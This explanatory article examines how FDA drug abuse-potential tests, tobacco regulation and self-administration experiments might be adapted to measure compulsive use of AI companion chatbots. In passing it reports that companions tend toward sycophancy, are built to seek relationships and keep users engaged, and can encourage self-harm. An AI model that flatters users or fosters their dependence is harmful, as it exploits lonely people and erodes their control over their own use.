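# Testing AI Companions for Dependence with Methods from Drug Abuse Testing and Gambling Regulation

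## AI companions and the meaning of dependence

An AI companion is an AI system designed or used for ongoing emotional or social interaction. Users talk to it as they would to a friend, partner or confidant. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate text, writes the replies at any hour and for as long as the user wants to continue. *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, reports that researchers have linked such conversations both to relief from loneliness and to addictive behavior. These mixed findings raise the question of whether regulators could assess how likely people are to lose control of their use of a companion, somewhat as they assess a new drug or a gambling machine.

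### Dedicated apps and general chatbots

Some companies sell companionship itself. Character.AI offers conversations with customizable characters and had more than 20 million monthly users in 2025. Replika lets users choose a relationship status, and about half of them had a romantic relationship with the chatbot in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service. The characters on such apps range from friends and lovers to anime figures and tend to be highly affirming, according to UTS (2026), an Australian university. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) counted 110 such platforms.

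The same authors found, however, that general-purpose tools still dominate people's relationships with AI. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are mainly for searching, writing and coding, and OpenAI says it did not design ChatGPT to replace or mimic human relationships. Yet these chatbots converse in a human tone, can draw on earlier conversations, and often do not avoid intimate subjects. They are also becoming warmer. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, meaning behavior that invites a personal bond, such as simulated emotion or self-disclosure. Scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

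Because of this overlap, the legal definition matters. One bill in Congress, the CHAT Act, would cover software whose "primary purpose" is to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication, which would probably exclude ChatGPT. Another, the GUARD Act, would cover any chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user, whatever else it does. The GUARD Act's approach looks better for a test of compulsive use, because a definition based on primary purpose would miss the products where most AI companionship takes place.

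### How many people use them

In spring 2025 Kirk and colleagues asked 2,028 UK adults, recruited to match the census, whether they had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year. A third (33%) had; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Among the people who had, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant and only 5% a dedicated companion. It is easy to misread that 5% as a share of all adults. The base is companionship users, as the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on the same survey, makes clear, so dedicated apps reached something like 1.7% of the sample. (The institute, a UK government body, puts general assistants at 58% rather than 68%. Its shares add up to 100 even though people could pick several products, so it was probably counting answers rather than people.)

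A newer survey found far higher use of dedicated apps. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports that 20.2% of 2,002 UK adults surveyed in December 2025 had ever used an AI companion on a platform such as Replika or Character.AI. Of those, 31.1% had tried one only once or twice, while 44% used one at least weekly and 7.6% daily.

Growth over half a year is unlikely to explain the gap between 1.7% and 20%. The surveys asked different questions. Kirk and colleagues asked which products people had used for company within a year, whereas Enock and Margetts asked chatbot users whether they had ever interacted with a companion, which includes anyone who once chatted with a cartoon character out of curiosity. The second sample also had a much higher share of AI users. In it, 92.7% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in an Ipsos survey for the BBC that Enock and Margetts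 cite. The UK's science and technology department, DSIT, found that 59% of adults had used generative AI in the previous three months. If chatbot users in the sample resemble chatbot users elsewhere, a crude correction lowers the 20% to about 13%.

American figures are lower. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half use chatbots. One in ten use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to the Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), which draws on the same survey. Young people report more use. In Britain, four in five people aged 18 to 24 have interacted with an AI companion, and roughly half of those are regular users, according to Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025). Among US teenagers, 12% use chatbots for emotional support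 and 16% for casual conversation, according to Pew figures reported in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026).

So the size of the exposed population depends a great deal on whether it includes everyone who has tried an app, only people who habitually confide in an AI companion, or only those in a relationship with one. None of these surveys measures how many people have lost control of their use.

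### The "addictive intelligence" proposal

Concern about addiction to AI companion apps goes back at least to 2023, when Hannah Marriott and Valentina Pitardi published a study of well-being and addiction among users of AI friendship apps. In August 2024, two researchers at the MIT Media Lab made a broader case for regulation in an essay for MIT Technology Review. *We need to prepare for ‘addictive intelligence’* (Mahari and Pataranutaporn, 2024) argued that lawmakers were neglecting the harms of seduction by AI. Mahari later recalled in Pondering AI's *Regulating Addictive AI with Robert Mahari* that the essay grew out of a conversation between the two friends about AI's effect on human relationships, a risk that hardly anyone seemed to be discussing.

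People have long worried about addiction to novels, television and social media, but people make that content, which limits how closely it can fit any one person. Mahari and Pataranutaporn argued that a generative model can produce endless material to suit whoever is using it. It also tends towards sycophancy, reflecting back what the user hopes to find. Someone who wants an AI to care about them writes in a way that draws out caring replies, and the replies confirm the hope. Because companies also earn more when people stay longer, Mahari and Pataranutaporn expected products that offer the pleasures of a relationship without its demands, and users who slowly lose the capacity for real relationships.

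Most of this was prediction. The essay's one usage figure also fits poorly with later surveys. It ranked sexual role-play as the second most common use in a million ChatGPT logs. Enock and Margetts found that 14% of weekly chatbot users engage in any role-play at least occasionally, while 91% use chatbots for practical tasks. Both findings could be true, since people may hide sexual use from a survey and a few heavy users can produce a large share of the logs.

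Mahari and Pataranutaporn suggested remedies including a tax on engagement, warnings like those on cigarette packets, and safeguards built into the product, as toymakers make toys too large for an infant to swallow. They imagined rules that would let a companion become more flirtatious if the user wished, but would tighten at signs of isolation or addiction, much as stock exchanges halt trading after a steep fall. They also called for standard practices for testing models with diverse groups of people, including vulnerable ones, but did not specify what such a test should measure.

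The psychologist Sherry Turkle raised the main objection to restricting AI companions in her work in the 1990s: who is to say that what you like is not what you deserve? A liberal state does not choose whom its citizens love, and restrictions might fall hardest on people who would otherwise have no company at all. This objection is strong against any rule that penalizes a companion for being attractive, but much weaker when a person wants to stop and cannot, because leaving that person alone does not respect their choice.

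Two later lines of work have made the proposal more concrete. Steigman (2026) reports in *Addictive by Design* that the legal scholar Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero would apply products-liability law to companions and treat harmful algorithms as design defects. However, liability mostly takes effect after someone has been harmed, and a claimant would still need evidence that the design caused the harm. In the four-week trial that followed their survey, Kirk and colleagues borrowed from pharmacology and varied relationship-seeking like the dose of a drug.

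### What the FDA means by abuse and dependence

Applying drug abuse testing methods to AI companions requires drug regulators' terms, which have narrower meanings than in everyday speech. The US Controlled Substances Act, which restricts drugs open to abuse, uses the terms "potential for abuse" and "dependence" but defines neither. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives working definitions in *Assessment of Abuse Potential of Drugs* (2017), its non-binding guidance for drug developers.

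The FDA defines drug abuse as the intentional, non-therapeutic use of a drug, even once, to achieve a desired psychological or physiological effect, such as euphoria, hallucinations, or a change in mood or thinking. The definition doesn't require habit or injury, so a student who takes a friend's painkiller once to get high has abused it. Abuse potential is the likelihood that a particular drug that acts on the central nervous system will be abused, and "abuse liability" means roughly the same thing.

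This definition of abuse is hard to apply to companions, because a medicine has a therapeutic purpose from which abuse departs, while a companion app sells the psychological effect itself. Taken literally, "non-therapeutic use for a change in mood" would apply to nearly every Replika user. Defining abuse as "use outside the intended purpose" would oddly include a lonely person who confides in ChatGPT but not one who confides in Replika. The core of the concept that can still be measured in companions is how strongly people seek a product for the way it makes them feel.

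Dependence can be physical or psychological. Physical dependence develops when the body adapts to repeated use of a drug, and it causes withdrawal signs and symptoms when a person stops abruptly or cuts the dose sharply. Psychological dependence is impaired control over use, which may be due to the drug's rewarding properties or to the distress a person feels without it. The FDA notes that psychological dependence is close to what other bodies call addiction. It is also the form that most clearly has a counterpart in the use of AI companions. Distress after losing a companion might resemble withdrawal, but only if the symptoms are new. Someone who was lonely before installing an app and is lonely again after deleting it may just have lost a source of relief.

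Tolerance is a reduced response to a specific dose after repeated use, so that a person needs a larger dose to get the same effect. To test for tolerance to AI companions, researchers must first decide what counts as a dose. They could measure it by minutes of conversation, number of messages or warmth of the replies, and a user might show tolerance by one measure but not another.

Reinforcement is the process by which an outcome makes the behavior that produced it more likely to recur. The FDA's list of definitions has no separate entry for reinforcement. The closest term is "rewarding properties", which the agency explains as a drug's ability to produce positive sensations that increase the likelihood of use. Relief can also reinforce behavior. A person may open an app every night because it ends an unpleasant feeling, even if they don't enjoy the conversation much.

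A drug can cause physical dependence without being abused. The FDA gives the examples of antidepressants and beta-blockers, which can produce physical dependence or tolerance after long use but which the agency does not associate with abuse. Beta-blockers dampen the effect of adrenaline on the heart. Over time the heart can become more sensitive to adrenaline to compensate, so a patient who stops suddenly may have a racing pulse and a rise in blood pressure. Stopping an antidepressant abruptly can cause dizziness, nausea and irritability. Both patients have adapted to a drug, but neither was taking it for pleasure, and a doctor would normally lower the dose in steps. Physical dependence becomes relevant to abuse potential when a drug is also rewarding, because people who already like the drug then have a further reason to keep taking it, which is to avoid withdrawal. Sadness at an AI companion's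 shutdown, however real, therefore cannot by itself show that the product is likely to produce compulsive use.

### Attraction, loss of control and harm

Public debate about "addictive" AI tends to conflate three questions that each need their own evidence: how attractive a product is, whether people lose control of their use, and whether it harms them.

Downloads, daily use and high ratings are evidence that people find AI companions attractive. The Congressional Research Service cites a figure of 220 million companion app downloads by July 2025, which shows little more than that many people were curious. Use is compulsive when a person repeatedly fails to control it despite wanting to or despite harm. Heavy use may or may not be compulsive. A widower who talks to a companion for two hours every evening and is content to continue is a devoted user. If he has repeatedly resolved to stop at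 midnight but is still typing at three, he has trouble controlling his use, and this would be true even if he spent half as many hours on it. App logs alone cannot identify compulsive use because they do not record what the user intended.

AI companions can harm people who have not lost control of their use. A single conversation that encourages self-harm may seriously harm someone who has barely used the product. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) includes vulnerability to "product sunsetting" among the traits it analyzes. When a company withdraws a companion, the loss can hurt people whose use was moderate and deliberate. Companions may also have benefits. One study that the Congressional Research Service describes found that they reduced loneliness in the moment throughout a week of use, most of all on the first day, but other work describes a cycle in which lonelier people spend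 more time with chatbots and grow lonelier still. Gottfried and colleagues found that Americans most commonly say chatbots neither help nor hurt their happiness or relationships. This is somewhat reassuring about the typical person, but a result for the whole public could easily conceal a small group in serious difficulty.

Kirk and colleagues partly separated the questions by scoring appeal, attachment and psychosocial health individually. Their attachment items covered feelings such as sadness when conversations ended and a wish to talk between sessions, which are closer to wanting than to trying and failing to stop.

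A regulator would want to detect loss of control before it became common, but this is harder with companions than with drugs. A new drug is tested before it goes on sale, and its molecule stays the same afterward. Companions already have millions of users, and a developer can quickly change the model, the memory or the character's manner, so a test result may no longer apply a few months later. Years of follow-up would give reliable answers, but too late to protect the first users. A quick test that only detected strong appeal would penalize companions for the quality that makes them comforting to lonely people. A useful test therefore has to pick up early signs of impaired control, distinguish them from ordinary enjoyment and attachment, and be cheap enough to repeat whenever the product changes significantly.

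## How regulators test a drug for abuse potential

Drug regulators have worked on detecting abuse potential early for about a century. *The Abuse Potential of Prescription Opioids in Humans* (Walsh and Babalonis, 2017) traces the laboratory methods to an opium epidemic in the early 1900s, which led the US government to set up a research program to find painkillers that people would not abuse. The FDA now recommends a sequence of tests that starts with the drug's chemistry, moves on to tests in rats and, if the drug seems likely to be abused, ends with tests in human volunteers.

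Tests for abuse potential check whether a drug has effects that people who enjoy drugs would seek out, and regulators treat the result as a forecast of abuse. Very little of the testing involves watching anyone lose control of their use, which could take months or years. Whether a similar forecast could work for AI companions depends on how each test works and how well the results have matched later abuse.

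### Four questions

The company that develops a drug runs the studies. A specialist group at the FDA, the Controlled Substance Staff, advises the company and reviews its data. Under the FDA's 2017 guidance, they work through four questions:

1. Does the drug, or any major substance that the body makes from it, act on the central nervous system?
2. If so, which animal studies should the company run next?
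3. Do the animal studies, or side effects such as euphoria in ordinary clinical trials, call for a human abuse potential study?
4. Does all the evidence together show that the drug has abuse potential and should come under the Controlled Substances Act?

The FDA does not recommend an abuse potential assessment for every drug, because drugs that people abuse almost always act on the central nervous system. If a drug acts on the brain but shows no signs of abuse potential in animals or patients, it will probably not need the human study, although the FDA wants the company to discuss the data before skipping the study.

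Most of the tests come fairly late, after mid-stage clinical trials have established the dose for patients. Recreational users tend to take several times the medical dose, so testers usually study the highest proposed dose and two or three times that amount. The company may have to repeat animal studies if their doses do not match the final ones. An AI companion has no medical dose, so a tester would need another basis for choosing a realistic level of exposure, such as the hours that the heaviest users already spend with it.

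The guidance is still current. The FDA announced it in *Assessment of Abuse Potential of Drugs; Guidance for Industry; Availability*, seven years after a first draft, and its website still lists the January 2017 text as final. The *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026), which lists the drafts the agency's drug center planned for this year, includes no revision. None of the four topics the center added in July concerns abuse potential (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*). That same month, however, the FDA issued separate guidance on psychedelics that allows companies to skip several of the usual tests.

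### Laboratory and animal tests

Researchers find out where a drug acts in the brain by exposing dozens of binding sites to it in the laboratory. These include receptors for dopamine, serotonin, opioids and cannabinoids, and the transporters that carry signaling chemicals back into cells. The FDA recommends testing at a concentration of at least 10 micromoles per liter, or many times the exposure that the company expects in patients. Binding shows only where a drug attaches, so further assays establish whether it activates a receptor, as heroin does, or blocks it, as the antidote for a heroin overdose does.

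Most of the sites have no known connection with abuse, and the FDA warns that a new mechanism may carry an unrecognized risk. The screen therefore helps researchers choose animal tests, but it cannot rule out abuse potential in a brain-active drug.

For AI companions, the closest equivalent to receptor screening is probably scoring a model's replies for relationship-seeking, as Kirk and colleagues did with 100 models. Testers could repeat this with every update. Like receptor screening, though, it would only find features that researchers already suspect, so a model that kept users talking in some other way would pass.

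Drug discrimination, one of the main animal tests, uses a rat's ability to tell bodily states apart. The cage has two levers. After an injection of a known drug of abuse, called the training drug, pressing one lever earns the rat food. After an injection of the vehicle, the inactive liquid that carries the drug, only the other lever does, so the rat has to choose by how it feels. Researchers typically increase the requirement to ten presses per reward and continue training until the rat chooses correctly more than 80% of the time. They then give it the new drug and let it press ten times. Neither lever produces food during this test, because a reward would teach the rat something new.

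If about 80% or more of the presses are on the training-drug lever, the result is called full generalization, and the new drug produces much the same sensations as the drug of abuse. Below 20%, there is no generalization. Anything in between is partial, and the FDA takes a result of 60% to 80% as a sign of some similarity. For example, if a rat trained on morphine presses the morphine lever seven times out of ten after receiving a new painkiller, the painkiller may have abuse potential. The study is valid only if a positive control, a drug that people are known to abuse, produces full generalization and the vehicle produces none.

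The test can identify abuse potential only in drugs that feel to the rat like the training drug. A drug with a new mechanism may feel different and still be one that people would abuse, so the FDA lets companies propose a different training drug in such cases.

Conditioned place preference tests a drug without comparing it to another drug. Researchers give a rat the drug on one side of a cage and the vehicle (the same preparation without the drug) on the other, and later see which side it prefers. A preference for the drug side suggests that the drug was rewarding. The test does not show reinforcement, because the rat did nothing to obtain the drug. The FDA considers it less sensitive and reliable than self-administration, in which an animal has to press a lever for each dose.

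All of these behavioral studies need the vehicle and a positive control for comparison. If the rats respond to the positive control no differently than to the vehicle, the study has not shown that it could detect abuse potential, so a finding of no abuse potential for the new drug is uninformative. Companies sometimes propose an unrestricted psychoactive drug as a negative control, but the FDA expects to accept only the vehicle, because such drugs have typically never been thoroughly assessed for abuse potential. By the same reasoning, a general-purpose chatbot would be a poor negative control in a study of AI companions, because nobody has shown that it has no abuse potential, even though it is unrestricted.

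Even with good controls, animal tests miss some drugs that people take for pleasure. Rats do not usually self-administer hallucinogens like LSD. In its July 2026 guidance, the FDA accepts that self-administration and place preference studies are not usually necessary for psychedelics, because these drugs typically produce no positive signal in them (*FDA Finalizes Guidance on Clinical Trial Design for Psychedelic Drug Development*, Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). When a test cannot detect abuse potential in a whole class of products, a negative result is not evidence that a product in that class lacks it.

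The other evidence that can lead to a human study comes from ordinary clinical trials, where doctors record side effects. Euphoria matters most, but hallucinations or a feeling of detachment can also raise suspicion. The FDA considers what the drug is for when it interprets these reports. If patients on an antidepressant report an elevated mood without clear euphoria, the agency is unlikely to infer abuse potential from that alone. It is stricter with psychedelics. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *FDA's New Psychedelic Drug Guidance Paves a Path to Approval* (2026) that investigators should now record euphoria as an adverse event even if the patient enjoyed it and even if it may be part of how the drug helps. An evaluator of AI companions would likewise have to decide whether to record a lonely user's pleasure in being understood as an adverse event, since it may be the product's benefit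 but is also the effect that people would return for.

### The human abuse potential study

According to Heal, Gosden and Smith (2025), in *Mind the gap! Addressing unresolved aspects of abuse potential evaluation and scheduling*, the FDA considers the human abuse potential study the most sensitive and accurate way to predict whether a drug will be abused, short of watching what happens after it goes on sale. The volunteers come from the part of the population most likely to experiment with a new drug. European regulators do not rely on these studies, but they will consider the results if a company has run one for the United States.

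Tests of esmethadone, an experimental antidepressant, show how such a study works. Esmethadone is the mirror-image form of methadone that lacks opioid activity, and it blocks the same brain receptor as ketamine. Because it resembles both methadone and ketamine, Shram, Henningfield and colleagues compared it with the opioid oxycodone in one trial and with ketamine in another (*The novel uncompetitive NMDA receptor antagonist esmethadone (REL-1017)*, 2023). Some of the researchers worked for Relmada Therapeutics, the company developing the drug.

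Volunteers must be experienced recreational users of the same general kind of drug as the one being tested. In the oxycodone trial, they had taken opioids for pleasure at least ten times, including at least once in the previous twelve weeks. Experienced users can recognize and tolerate the effects, whereas nobody has established that people new to drugs give accurate ratings. The FDA excludes anyone who is currently dependent on a drug other than caffeine or nicotine, or who is in treatment or recovery. The study therefore measures a drug's appeal only to people who can still control their drug use.

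Volunteers then go through a qualification phase, in which each takes a placebo and the positive control, usually without knowing which is which. They rate how much they like the drug at that moment on a scale from 0 to 100. *Abuse Potential and Pharmacodynamic Characteristics of Oral and Intranasal Eluxadoline* defines 0 as "strong disliking", 50 as neutral and 100 as "strong liking". To qualify, a volunteer has to score the placebo between 40 and 60 and the positive control outside that range, and the two scores must differ by at least 15 points. Someone who gives the placebo 58 and the control 70 does not qualify, because the difference is only 12. Shram and colleagues also required a score of at least 65 for the control.

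Many volunteers fail to qualify, even when tested with drugs that have known abuse potential. A study of the sleeping drug lemborexant used two older sleeping drugs, zolpidem and suvorexant, as positive controls. Of the 107 volunteers who failed to qualify, 35 could not tell suvorexant from placebo and 22 could not tell zolpidem from placebo, with 15 people in both groups, according to *The abuse potential of lemborexant, a dual orexin receptor antagonist*. Excluding these people makes the study more sensitive, but the average scores then do not describe how the general public would respond.

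The treatment phase is a crossover, in which every volunteer takes every treatment, one at a time and in random order, so each person acts as their own comparison. The FDA recommends testing three or more doses of the new drug, one or two doses of the positive control, and a placebo. Shram and colleagues gave esmethadone at 25 mg (the proposed daily dose), 75 mg, and 150 mg (the most that people could tolerate). They left at least 11 days between treatments so that one drug would not affect the ratings of the next. Neither the volunteers nor the staff know who is getting which treatment. If one drug is a tablet and another an infusion, everyone receives a tablet and an infusion each time, with a dummy in place of any drug that is not due.

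Volunteers typically rate the drug every half hour for the first few hours and less often for the rest of the day. In the esmethadone trials, they rated it 16 times over two days. The main outcome is each person's highest liking score for each treatment. Secondary ratings include how "high" the volunteer feels and, the next day, whether they would take the drug again. Researchers can also check the ratings against physical signs, such as the smaller pupils that opioids cause.

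The weak point of these tests is keeping participants from knowing which drug they took. People can easily tell a strong dose of LSD from a sugar pill, and Heal and colleagues note that this makes a workable placebo hard to find. Applied Clinical Trials reports that the FDA now accepts that a human study may be unnecessary when researchers already understand a psychedelic's effects and abuse well. Studies of AI companions would probably be hard to blind too, because a user can tell within a few messages whether a chatbot is affectionate.

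### Three comparisons and their margins

The analysis compares the average peak liking scores for the positive control (C), the placebo (P) and the new drug (T). The FDA wants three results:

- C − P > δ1. People like the known drug of abuse more than placebo by more than a margin, δ1, so the study is capable of detecting abuse potential.
- C − T > δ2. People like the new drug less than the known one. The margin δ2 can be zero.
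- T − P < δ3. If people like the new drug more than placebo at all, the difference is smaller than a margin, δ3.

The FDA does not fix the margins. They depend on the rating scale, the class of drug and how people take it, and the company has to choose and justify them before the study begins. Shram and colleagues used 15, 0 and 11 points. They took the 11 from a meta-analysis of eight earlier human abuse potential studies. They set no margins for the secondary ratings because there was no basis for any in the literature. No such body of results exists yet for AI companions, so a margin of 11 points on a "companion liking" scale would be a guess.

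A study estimates each difference from a sample of volunteers, so the estimate has to clear its margin by enough to allow for sampling error. In an invented study, the average peak scores are 51 for placebo, 85 for the control and 60 for the new drug, and each difference has a standard error of 3. The FDA recommends one-sided tests at the 5% level, which means checking whether each estimate still clears its margin after moving it 1.645 standard errors, or about 4.9 points, in the unfavorable direction.

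| Comparison | Difference | Bound after allowing for error | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control minus placebo | 85 − 51 = 34 | at least 29.1 | more than 15 | passes |
| Control minus new drug | 85 − 60 = 25 | at least 20.1 | more than 0 | passes |
| New drug minus placebo | 60 − 51 = 9 | at most 13.9 | less than 11 | fails |

The study was valid, and volunteers clearly liked the new drug less than the control. The measured difference from placebo was 9 points, below the margin of 11, but the true difference could plausibly be as large as 9 + 1.645 × 3 = 13.9 points. The company therefore has not shown that people respond to its drug as they do to a placebo.

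The drug's developer could repeat the test with more volunteers. If the scores stayed the same, the standard error would have to fall from 3 to about 1.2 to bring the upper bound below 11. That would take roughly six times as many people, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. With the original sample size, the new drug would have passed only with an average score of 57 or less.

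Esmethadone met all the criteria. In both trials, completed by 47 and 51 people, volunteers liked every dose less than the positive control, and every dose was statistically equivalent to placebo. Lemborexant did not meet all the criteria, because volunteers liked all three doses more than placebo, and its peak liking scores did not differ significantly from those for zolpidem or suvorexant. It is still an approved sleeping drug, because a finding of abuse potential usually leads to legal controls on a medicine rather than a ban.

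### Why the FDA presumes that a drug is abusable

In a trial of whether a drug works, researchers start by assuming that it doesn't, and the company has to prove otherwise. A human abuse potential study is a safety study, so the FDA reverses the starting assumption. Researchers assume that the new drug is as open to abuse as the positive control and that people like it more than placebo, and the company has to supply evidence against this.

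The reason for the FDA's approach is that a company gains nothing from a small or careless study. Suppose the invented company had recruited too few people, so that the standard error was 6 instead of 3. Under the usual approach, researchers would test whether volunteers liked the drug more than placebo. The 9-point difference would be only 1.5 standard errors, so the company could announce that it had found no statistically significant difference from placebo. Under the FDA's approach, the upper bound rises to 18.9 points and the drug fails by more than before.

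The drug also has to pass at every dose, so the FDA doesn't ask for a statistical correction for multiple comparisons. Researchers normally need one because each extra test adds a chance of succeeding by luck, but here each extra dose makes it harder for the drug to pass.

This reversed burden of proof may be the most useful thing that regulators of AI companions could adopt from drug testing. A developer can now point out that no study has shown its product to be addictive, even though hardly anyone has run a study capable of showing it. However, any companion that people enjoy will score well above an inert comparison product, so nearly all of them would fail a requirement to resemble placebo. Comparing companions with a positive control would be more informative, but the control must be a product that researchers agree is likely to produce compulsive use, and they have not agreed on one.

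### How well liking scores predict abuse

Researchers have used people's own ratings to assess abuse liability since the 1940s, and people tend to take more of substances with higher ratings, both in the laboratory and outside it, according to *Foods are differentially associated with subjective effect report questions of abuse liability*. However, a review of tamper-resistant painkillers, *Designing Opioids That Deter Abuse*, concluded that although drug liking can be measured, its direct relation to actual abuse is unclear.

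The best figures come from *Identification of Optimal Measures of Human Abuse Potential* (Shram, Levy-Cooperman and colleagues, 2020), which pooled the results for positive controls and placebos from 19 studies with 570 recreational drug users. Peak liking scores for drugs of abuse and placebo differed by more than one standard deviation on average, which is large for a psychological measure. Peak scores also worked better than averages over the whole session, which varied more and showed smaller effects.

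Predicting abuse after a drug goes on sale is harder. The same researchers compared the liking results with reports of abuse-related problems from after the drugs' release and found a correlation of 0.52, so differences in liking accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the reports (0.52² ≈ 0.27). The correlation is also a rough estimate. If each of the 19 studies supplied one data point, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.09 to 0.79.

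The correlation of 0.52 may understate the test's value. All the drugs compared were positive controls, which researchers had chosen because people like them, and a correlation tends to look weaker when the sample leaves out the low end of the range. Reports of abuse are also a crude measure, since they depend on how many people take a drug and how diligently doctors report problems. Even so, ranking two well-liked products by a difference of a few points would be hard to defend. The test's record supports using it to sort drugs into broad groups, which is roughly how the FDA uses it, alongside all the other evidence.

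Shram and colleagues analyzed how the ratings in nine of the studies moved together. Positive effects and euphoria accounted for 77% of the variance and negative effects for 18%. Most of the remainder reflected the particular pharmacology of each drug. The standard questionnaires therefore mainly measure how pleasant the experience is. Asking more questions of this type about an AI companion would measure its appeal more precisely but would reveal little about whether users can stop.

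### Tobacco and other products with no medical use

Most AI companions have no medical use, and the closest precedent for regulating such a product is tobacco. The Controlled Substances Act expressly excludes tobacco, and no regulator could approve a cigarette as safe and effective. In 2009 Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco products through the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. A company that wants to sell a new type of tobacco product generally has to show that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA considers the effects on the whole population, including how likely current users are to quit and others are to start. Its rules for these applications call for information on abuse liability.

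The studies borrow many of their methods from drug testing. Volunteers, usually regular smokers, try the new product and rate how much they like it, how far it relieves their urge to smoke and whether they would use it again, while researchers measure the nicotine in their blood. Researchers often use the smoker's own brand of cigarette as the high end of the scale and nicotine gum as the low end, where a drug study would use a known drug of abuse and a placebo. The results place the new product between two that are already on sale and whose appeal regulators know well.

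This also changes what counts as a good score. A less harmful product that smokers find as unappealing as nicotine gum may do little for public health, because they will go back to cigarettes. One that they like almost as much as cigarettes could persuade many of them to switch, but could also attract teenagers who have never smoked. The FDA has to weigh the benefit to smokers against the risk to teenagers, and the abuse liability result helps it judge both.

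The tobacco model suits AI companions better than the medical one in some ways. It doesn't require a product to have a medical purpose or a recommended dose, and it allows for a product that helps some people and makes others dependent. A regulator could ask whether a new companion makes users more dependent than those already on the market do, without having to show that it resembles a placebo. But tobacco regulators began with decades of evidence about the harm cigarettes do and how hard they are to quit. No companion has a comparable record, so a tester could rank companions without knowing whether even the highest-ranked one is dangerous.

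There is also some evidence that the rating scales work without a drug. Researchers have used them for foods, and *Subjective and Cardiovascular Responses to an Acute Laboratory Gambling Task* gave standard drug questionnaires to people who had just gambled in a laboratory. One of the questionnaires, the Addiction Research Center Inventory, had already detected effects of gambling in earlier work. It could presumably detect the effects of a conversation too. To show that the scores predict compulsive use, researchers would need a set of products with both laboratory ratings and records of what happened to their users, as Shram and colleagues had for drugs.

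## Measuring how much people will work or pay for access

In self-administration tests, the subject has to press a lever, click a mouse or give up money to get the product, and the tester records how much the subject will work or pay for it. The results can differ a good deal from the ratings in a human abuse potential study, since a volunteer can rate an AI companion 90 out of 100 and never open it again. *Translational medications development for methamphetamine use disorder*, a review of research on treating methamphetamine addiction, describes poor agreement between what people say about a drug and how much of it they take in the laboratory. Medication also changes ratings more readily than intake, so a treatment can lower people's opinion of a drug without much changing how much they take.

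### How rats earn a drug

Hiranita (2015), in *Medications Discovery*, calls intravenous self-administration the gold standard among animal tests of abuse potential, with fewer false positives and false negatives than the alternatives. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food, starting with one press per reward and later needing ten. NINDS's *Rat Intravenous Self-Administration*, a protocol from the US institute for neurological research, allows about a week for this. Researchers then replace the food with a known drug of abuse, such as heroin or cocaine, which is infused into the rat's vein each time the rat completes the required presses. Rats typically need about 20 daily one-hour sessions before they take a steady amount. A second lever does nothing, so presses on it help to show whether the drug is just making the rat restless.

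Next, the researchers swap the drug for an inactive solution such as saline. The rat keeps pressing for a while, then largely stops, which shows that it was working for the drug. *A critical assessment of the abuse, dependence and associated safety risks* (Heal, Gosden and Smith, 2024) recommends giving the rat the new drug only after that. If the rat earns significantly more of the new drug than of the inactive solution, the new drug is reinforcing, and people may well abuse it.

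The FDA asks for small doses, each a fraction of the amount that would match a patient's exposure, because a rat satisfied by one dose has no reason to press again. The drug goes into a vein so that the rat feels the effect soon enough to connect it with pressing. A companion test would need similarly small portions. If a few clicks unlocked a whole evening of conversation, users would not need to click again, and the tester would learn little about how strongly the conversation reinforced clicking.

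Unlike drug discrimination, self-administration doesn't require the new drug to feel like the training drug. Heal and colleagues note that rats trained on heroin will readily take cocaine, MDMA or benzodiazepines, which are sedatives. This suggests that an evaluator could compare a companion chatbot with a video feed or a slot-machine game, even though people use them for different experiences.

### Schedules and the breakpoint

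A schedule of reinforcement is the rule that sets how much work earns a reward. Under a fixed ratio, the requirement stays the same, so a rat on a fixed ratio of 10 must press 10 times for every dose. Under a progressive ratio, the requirement rises after each reward, for example from 3 presses to 6, 9 and 12, until the animal gives up. The requirement at which it stops is the breakpoint. According to Heal and colleagues, rats typically stop at about 10 presses for an inactive solution, 20 to 30 for a weak reinforcer, 30 to 40 for a moderate one and 70 to 100 for a strong one.

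A fixed ratio therefore shows whether a drug is reinforcing, and a progressive ratio shows how strongly. The FDA nevertheless wants final testing at a fixed ratio of 10, rather than at a higher ratio or on a progressive schedule. Its guidance doesn't explain why, but the most likely reason is that the agency uses the animal study to help decide whether to ask for a human study, which is a yes-or-no decision. Requiring 50 presses per dose could make a weak reinforcer look inert, while requiring only one could let an animal earn a fair number of doses by accident.

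The breakpoint can also be a misleading measure of value. In *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, 29 rats worked for cocaine on some days and for water sweetened with saccharin on others. Their breakpoint for cocaine was twice as high. The researchers then let the same rats choose between the two and concluded, as the title indicates, that cocaine ranks low. Cocaine is a stimulant, so it may make a rat press harder. Similarly, an AI companion could have a high breakpoint when users click to continue a conversation they have already started, but the same users might choose an evening with a friend over the companion.

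### Drugs that animals refuse

Cannabis, like hallucinogens, is a drug that people enjoy and animals tend to refuse. In the 1970s and 1980s researchers repeatedly failed to get rats or rhesus monkeys to self-administer THC, its main psychoactive ingredient. Squirrel monkeys later did so on a fixed ratio of 10, including monkeys that had never received any drug before. Heal and colleagues say the earlier attempts failed because the test needs a fairly concentrated solution in water, and THC hardly dissolves in water. If they are right, those failures don't show that the animals disliked THC.

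The FDA lets companies propose skipping the test for cannabis-like drugs and psychedelics. A work test could also fail to detect the appeal of AI companions, in their case because much of it may depend on memory and a shared history, which take weeks to build. Someone who spends an hour in a laboratory with a newly created character may see little reason to click for more, even if the same character matters a lot to a user in the third month.

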